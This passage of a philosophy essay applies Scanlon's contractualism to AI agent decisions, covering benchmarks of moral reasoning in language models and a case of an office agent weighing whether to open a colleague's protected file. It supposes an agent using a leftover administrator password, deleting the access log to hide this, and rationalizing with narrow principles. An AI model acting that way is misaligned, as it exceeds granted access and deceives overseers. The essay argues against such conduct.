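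These differences are weak evidence about the theories themselves. Each theory had its own scenarios and criteria, so the contractualist ones may have been harder or easier to satisfy. The lowest contractualist score may also be misleading, because companies often release only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a summary can leave out points the model considered. That score belongs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose final answers under the same theory scored 72.6%.

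The scores measure whether a model mentions the points that experts expect, not whether it reaches the right verdict. In a check on 30 scenarios from the main benchmark, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, and both sets scored about the same. This is sensible for a test of reasoning, but a theory could leave every case open and still score highly, so we can't use the scores to judge whether a theory is indeterminate.

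The definition of contractualism is also out of date. It requires models to weigh the strongest individual complaints and not to combine benefits and harms across people, but in his 2025 paper Scanlon lets the opposing reasons of several people count together. A model that followed his current view when choosing between five swimmers and one might therefore lose points. The models tested are from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which may score quite differently.

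### Which objections single out contractualism

The table below roughly compares contractualism with each rival. "Worse" means the objection is more serious for contractualism than for the rival. Indeterminacy here includes underdetermination. The utilitarian judges each act by the welfare it produces.

| Objection | Utilitarianism | Kantian ethics | Ross's duties | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
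| Circularity | Worse | Slightly worse | Worse | Better |
| Redundancy | Worse | About equal | Worse | About equal |
| Indeterminacy | Worse | About equal | Slightly better | Better |
| Intractability | Slightly better | Worse | Worse | About equal |

Ross does well on circularity and redundancy partly because he doesn't try to explain why his duties have authority. Utilitarianism's advantage over contractualism is harder to dismiss, because utilitarians, like contractualists, offer a general explanation of right and wrong, and theirs makes fewer moral assumptions and sets a more definite goal.

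But a definite target is useful only if it is the right one, and a utilitarian program could meet its target exactly by leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

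## A criterion of wrongness or a check in deliberation

Utilitarians have a standard answer to the complaint that nobody can calculate all the effects of an act. They say their theory explains what makes acts right, but people don't have to consult it when choosing what to do. This answer distinguishes a criterion of wrongness, which is an account of what it is for an act to be wrong, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Doctors may define a fever as a temperature above 38°C, but a parent without a thermometer can sensibly check for one by feeling the child's forehead. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who point to the practical difficulties of applying the theory overlook this distinction.

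If contractualists can use the same distinction, their theory could be true even though nobody can run the full test. The taxi firm's software would still need a procedure, but the firm could look for one that differs from the criterion.

### Living by a standard without thinking about it

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton described how a criterion can guide someone who rarely thinks about it. His "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living in the way that does the most good but, as *The Alienation Objection* explains, has no special concern to think like a consequentialist. Such a person might visit his wife in hospital because he loves her, without comparing the visit to a donation to charity. The criterion still guides him because he would change his way of life if he came to believe that another one would do much more good.

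Cocking and Oakley (1995) replied that this doesn't make consequentialism compatible with friendship. They thought the trouble lay in the man's underlying disposition as well as his motives. His friends might reasonably feel less secure if they knew he would drop them once the friendship stopped serving the greater good.

A contractualist version seems less open to this reply. Few people would feel insecure on learning that a friend would stop doing things he could not justify to others. The taxi firm's customers might even welcome a similar arrangement, in which the software follows fixed rules and the firm rewrites a rule if it turns out that people could reasonably reject it.

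### What Scanlon would give up

Scanlon can't say that his theory is only a criterion of wrongness as easily as a utilitarian can. In his 2025 paper, he says that an account of morality should describe how people think when they are unsure what morality requires, though it doesn't have to agree with all their current judgments, some of which are probably mistaken. Part of the case for contractualism is that it seems to describe what we are doing when we wonder whether a promise to a dying person still binds us. If Scanlon said that nobody should think in this way, he would lose that support. Bales's utilitarian wouldn't lose any such support, because he never claimed that people think about total welfare when they make moral decisions.

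The retreat would also weaken Scanlon's answer to the question of acceptance, which relies on having taken everyone's reasons seriously. If nobody at the taxi firm ever considered Owen's reasons, the firm can only tell him that its rule would have passed if someone had checked it. He might still accept this weaker reply.

Scanlon doesn't have to treat contractualism as only a criterion of wrongness, however. People can follow familiar principles about promises most of the time and compare objections only when it is unclear whether an exception applies. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, similarly argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules. But Scanlon, unlike Hooker, needs the comparison of objections to remain part of moral thinking, at least in unclear cases.

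### Testing the rule that a machine decides by

People could use contractualism to test a machine's decision procedure instead of asking the machine to test its acts. In a footnote, Scanlon considers extending contractualism from acts to maxims, meaning general policies about what to count as a reason. He suggests that it would be wrong to hold a maxim of giving no weight to the need to establish a missing norm, because people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this. A machine's decision procedure is also a policy about which reasons to act on, so people can ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that lets a machine use it.

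Suppose a company is choosing a rule for an AI agent that sometimes comes across files that employees have protected. The company could let the agent apply Scanlon's test each time and open the file if nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it. Or it could let the agent open a protected file only with permission from the owner or someone else entitled to give it.

The first rule sounds more contractualist, but an agent following it will make mistakes. If it considers 1,000 files a year and 5% of its decisions wrongly expose a file, 50 owners will lose their privacy, and nobody will know beforehand which ones. Under the second rule, some work will be late because people have to wait for permission. If the owners' objection to the first rule is stronger than other employees' objection to the second, contractualists should choose the second, even though an agent that follows it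 never thinks about rejection.

This approach deals well with intractability, because people can make the comparison in advance and count the machine's likely mistakes among the burdens. It helps less with circularity and indeterminacy, because someone still has to judge whether insecure files are worse than late work. A permission rule also leaves some questions open, such as who may give permission when the owner has left the company, so the agent may still need a way to think about objections while it works.

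### Four uses of a check

A deliberative check is a question that an agent asks about a proposed action, alongside other considerations. The answer may lead the agent to block, flag or revise the action, but it does not settle the choice alone. Contractualism could supply at least four such checks, and the objections affect them differently.

A machine could use contractualism as a check by listing the people its action would affect and the objection each might make. It doesn't have to decide which objections are reasonable, so circularity and indeterminacy are minor problems. Intractability is also a minor problem, because an incomplete list is better than none. The redundancy objection succeeds only if the machine had already considered everything on the list.

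A veto is more ambitious because it needs a verdict: the machine refuses to act on a principle that someone could reasonably reject. Circularity and indeterminacy therefore limit vetoes to fairly clear cases. Intractability is less serious than one might expect, because rejecting a principle takes much less searching than approving one. But rejecting one principle doesn't show that the act is wrong, because a narrower principle might permit it. After a veto, the machine should look for another principle or another act, and it should also apply the check to doing nothing.

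The check can also break ties. Suppose two schedules for cleaning an office would each cause 12 hours of disturbance a month, one by disturbing 12 people for an hour each and the other by disturbing one person for all 12 hours. A machine that adds up the hours would rank the schedules equally, but the person who would bear all 12 has a much stronger objection than anyone has to the other schedule. The redundancy objection fails here because the totals leave out how the disturbance is distributed. Comparing the two remaining options also takes little computing. But someone must still judge how strong each objection is, and the objections may be equally strong.

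Finally, a machine could use contractualism to explain a decision to the people who lost out. The charge of redundancy is strongest here, because these people mainly need to know the facts that defeated their objection. An explanation takes little computation, but it is honest only if the machine compared the objections before it decided. If the comparison gave no clear result, the machine should say so.

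### A colleague's protected file

Suppose Nadia asks the office agent to finish a grant application by five o'clock. The form requires last year's staff costs, and the exact total is in a spreadsheet of salaries that her colleague Henrik has protected. Henrik is on a flight. The agent could open the file anyway, because it still has an administrator's password from a job it did last week.

A rule against unauthorized access forbids this, but an estimate of the likely harms and benefits favors it. Suppose the exact figure would raise the chance of winning a $300,000 grant from 50% to 60%, an expected gain of $30,000. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the salaries would leak and do $500,000 of harm, the expected harm is only $500.

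The agent can run the contractualist check in four steps:

1. **List the people affected.** They include Nadia, Henrik, the employees whose salaries are in the file, and everyone else at the company who protects files.
2. **State the principle it would be acting on.** An agent may open a protected file whenever it expects the benefits to outweigh the harms.
3. **Find the strongest objection.** As with Chloe's private archive, the protection would last only until an agent found a good enough reason to look.
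4. **Look for an alternative that is easier to accept.** An agent may open a protected file only with permission, and must otherwise do its best without it.

Nadia could object to the alternative because it might lose her the grant. But the agent can ask the finance director for the total, or enter an estimate and label it as one. Her objection is therefore weaker than the objection to the first principle, and the agent should leave the file closed. This reasoning assumes that Henrik is entitled to protect the file and that secure files matter more than a modest improvement in Nadia's chances, but it doesn't assume that opening the file is wrong.

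The rule against unauthorized access gives the same verdict faster and is harder for an agent to argue its way around. For this case alone, the company could do without the check, though the check also directs the agent to a better way of helping, since Nadia needs one number and not everybody's salary. The check is more useful when the rule is unclear. If Henrik had shared the file with the agent for last week's job and forgotten to withdraw access, the agent might count as authorized. But people who share a file for one job could reasonably reject a principle that lets an agent use it for any other.

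The check can also show that a rule needs an exception. If a colleague collapsed and a protected file listed his allergies, he could reasonably reject a ban on opening the file. That doesn't mean the agent should be free to break the ban whenever it concludes that someone could reasonably reject it. The company could instead create an emergency procedure that opens medical files and alerts their owners.

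The harm estimate leaves out the effects of the principle, because opening one file barely affects the security of the others. A designer could try to fix this by adding the damage from lost trust. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Henrik would find out, and that this would do $20,000 of damage, for an expected cost of $2,000. If the agent could reduce the chance to 1% by deleting the access log, the expected cost would fall to $200. Hiding the act therefore makes it look better under the revised estimate. It makes the act look worse under the contractualist check, since employees would object even more strongly to a principle that let agents open their files secretly.

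### Combining the check with other theories

An agent that uses the check alongside a harm estimate may count the same harm twice. Suppose a designer gives the grant a score of +30 and Henrik's loss of privacy a score of −20. The total is +10, which favours opening the file. If the designer then subtracts another 20 because Henrik could object to losing his privacy, the total becomes −10, and the verdict reverses without any new information. This is a practical form of the redundancy objection. The designer could avoid it by adding only what the first score left out, such as other employees' loss of security, or by using the check as an unscored veto.

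Designers who are unsure which moral theory is true face a larger problem. One proposal is to assign each theory a credence (degree of confidence) and choose the act with the highest expected moral value, but nothing in contractualism determines what number should represent its verdict. Suppose a designer has 60% confidence in utilitarianism and 40% in contractualism, and opening the file has a value of +30 under utilitarianism. If the designer represents the contractualist verdict as −20, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, and the agent opens the file. If the designer represents it as −100, the expected value is −22, and the agent doesn't.

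Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to the credence given to it, and bargain and vote. With this method, the designer no longer needs a common unit of moral value. But someone has to choose the voting rules, and the results may be hard to justify to the people they affect. Contractualist delegates might, for instance, give up Henrik's privacy in exchange for support on an issue they care about more. Henrik could fairly complain that the trade has nothing to do with the strength of his objection.

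Combining theories would be unnecessary if they all agreed. In *On What Matters*, Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule-consequentialism do agree, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. But he reached this result partly by revising the theories. He urged Scanlon to give up the individualist restriction, which Scanlon still accepts in the form he considers proper. Parfit's claim also doesn't cover utilitarians who judge each act separately, who are the most likely to open Henrik's file. And if philosophers have adjusted all three theories to fit the same moral convictions, the theories' agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

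A simpler arrangement is to rank the methods. The company's rules would exclude some acts, the contractualist check would send others back for revision, and the harm estimate would choose among those that remain. The company would not need a common scale for comparing the theories, but it would have to defend the ranking.

### Holding language models to one theory

There is some evidence that language models do better when they can draw on several theories. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5. They varied whether the models had to reason in structured steps, and whether the models could choose their moral frameworks or had to keep to one. When kept to one framework, the models answered each scenario under each of the five theories from *MoReBench*, including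 Scanlon's contractualism. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| | Free choice of framework | Held to one framework |
|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| No structured steps | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Structured steps improved accuracy by seven percentage points when the models could choose their frameworks, but not when they had to keep to one. The combined effect appeared in five of the six models.

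The 53.4% accuracy is an average across all five frameworks, so accuracy under contractualism alone could have been higher or lower. A free mixture of frameworks might also have beaten the average without beating the best single framework.

In a separate test of compliance rather than accuracy, Huang and colleagues checked whether GPT-5 and two open-weight models could keep to an assigned framework. Another language model judged which framework dominated each step. When the models were told to use only contractualism, it dominated 94.6% of responses but only 82.7% of individual steps. For utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, the step figures were between 95.8% and 97.5%. The gap may be partly because contractualists have to discuss burdens and duties, which a judge could mistake for utilitarian or Kantian reasoning.

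The answer keys limit what we can conclude from the accuracy figures. Huang and colleagues took their scenarios and correct answers from existing collections of everyday moral questions. One collection uses a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Its correct answer for a lie about a child's age is "bad", so a model that answered "very bad" would be marked wrong. In an earlier pilot study, the six models averaged only 30.9% on this collection, where guessing would give 20%. Its answers also reflect social expectations, which may differ from moral principles. A model that applied Scanlon's test perfectly could lose marks for rejecting a common prejudice, and mixing frameworks might improve accuracy mainly by bringing a model's answers closer to common opinion.

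The pilot study also gave a reason not to judge models by how ethical they sound. A language model rated the ethical soundness of each step in the six models' reasoning, and all six averaged above 80%. Their ratings stayed high even on the collection where most of their answers were wrong.

### A check without authority

Critics could argue that a check is worse than useless if it settles nothing by itself. An agent could list Henrik's objection, report having considered it, and open the file anyway. Nadia might then trust the decision more than she should.

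The agent could also use the check to rationalize what it already wanted to do. Suppose it tests a principle that permits an agent to read one number in a protected file when the owner is on a flight, a grant is at stake and the owner would surely agree. Hardly anyone would object to such a narrow principle. But if the agent can write a new one for every file it wants to open, employees in effect live under a broad principle that they could reasonably reject.

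An agent with several moral theories available may be easier to talk out of an objection. Huang and colleagues tried to persuade two open-weight models to change their moral judgments. The models changed or modified their judgments in 88.3% of attempts when their original reasoning had switched between moral frameworks, and in 68.3% when it had kept to one. The difference was greatest, at 80% against 40%, when the persuader argued that the opposite choice would produce more welfare. The experiment used only 40 pieces of reasoning, so the exact figures are uncertain.

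The company can reduce both risks by letting the check stop acts that the rules permit, but never permit acts that the rules forbid. The agent would then not be allowed to open Henrik's file, however ingenious its defence of doing so. The company should also write the main principles in advance, at a level of detail that employees can understand and rely on.

The company can test whether the agent ignores the check by giving it proposals that people have already judged. Suppose it mixes 100 clearly objectionable proposals with 100 harmless ones. If the agent lists the objections but goes ahead with 90 of the objectionable proposals anyway, the check has little effect. If the agent blocks 60 of the harmless ones, Nadia and her colleagues have a serious complaint of their own. A check that can only block proposals makes it more likely that harmless ones will be blocked, so the company needs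 to measure both kinds of mistake.

### Universalization in Claude's constitution

Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses ideas of this kind as aids to judgment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution setting out the values it wants Claude to have. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes an 84-page document, written mainly for Claude, that explains the reasons behind those values. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the aim is to teach the model how to think as well as what to do.

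The January constitution mentions universalization only briefly. It suggests that the golden rule, veils of ignorance, and asking which policies one would want a broader class of agents to follow can be helpful. It doesn't define wrongness in these terms or require every act to pass such a test. It also asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and to take seriously the views of those who would object.

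This is close to contractualism but differs in two important ways. First, Scanlon asks what people could reasonably *reject*, which protects self-sacrificing people, whereas an assistant that asked only what people could accept might impose too much on them. Second, a veil of ignorance can favour a different verdict from Scanlon's test. If you had an equal chance of being anyone in the World Cup case, you might accept a tiny risk of being Jones in exchange for an uninterrupted match, but Jones could still object once the shocks had started.

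The question about a broader class of agents especially suits a language model. When Ruth asks what would happen if everyone broke promises as she does, she imagines something her own choice won't bring about. But many copies of a model may face similar choices on the same day, and they will tend to choose similarly. If one copy opens a protected file, others probably will too.

Under the constitution, Claude should also keep a very strong default of acting in conventional, expected ways, and treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. Like a check that works in one direction, this offers some protection against rationalization. The drawback is that Claude will seldom act on even a sound objection to a convention, though it can still tell people about the objection.

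### When the check gives no verdict

Sometimes the check will leave an agent unable to decide. The agent then needs fallback rules, and people should choose them beforehand by asking which ones nobody could reasonably reject. Four are especially useful: asking the people affected, deferring to someone with authority, preferring acts that can be undone, and following convention.

Asking is often best, but the agent has to ask the right person. Nadia can't give permission to open Henrik's file, however well she explains why she needs it. Levine and colleagues think that negotiation between real people is particularly important in new situations that involve several parties and need a definite agreement. They also point out that designers must decide when to involve people and what information to collect from them. If an agent asks too often, people will learn to approve its requests without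 reading them, so it should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

Deferring means handing over the decision, not just collecting information for it. If Henrik can't answer, the agent could refer the matter to his manager, as long as the company has made the manager responsible for the file. The agent should present Henrik's likely objection as well as Nadia's need, so that the manager hears both sides.

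While it waits, the agent should prefer steps that people can later reverse. Nadia can correct an estimate on a draft application, but once the agent's user has seen a salary, nobody can undo the disclosure. Waiting can also be irreversible. If the grant closes at five, a request for permission that arrives at six is too late to help Nadia. The agent therefore has to compare what each person would lose permanently, including what they would lose if it did nothing.

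Convention can settle questions that comparing objections leaves open, such as whether colleagues may read each other's shared calendars. The agent should follow the office's usual practice if people accept it and it treats them fairly. A practice of reading protected files would not qualify if the owners didn't know about it, even if nobody had ever complained.

These rules can conflict, and the company will have to decide which comes first. For Nadia's application, the agent could message Henrik and the finance director at once and prepare a draft with a labelled estimate. If neither has replied by ten to five, it could ask Nadia whether to submit the draft. It would not open the file.

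An agent that keeps running into the same problem should report it. Scanlon imagines someone who often walks past a pond where unsupervised children play. That person may have to rescue a drowning child, but also has reason to press for a fence or a lifeguard. If a company's agents keep finding old passwords that still work, the company should cancel them instead of leaving each agent to decide whether to use them.
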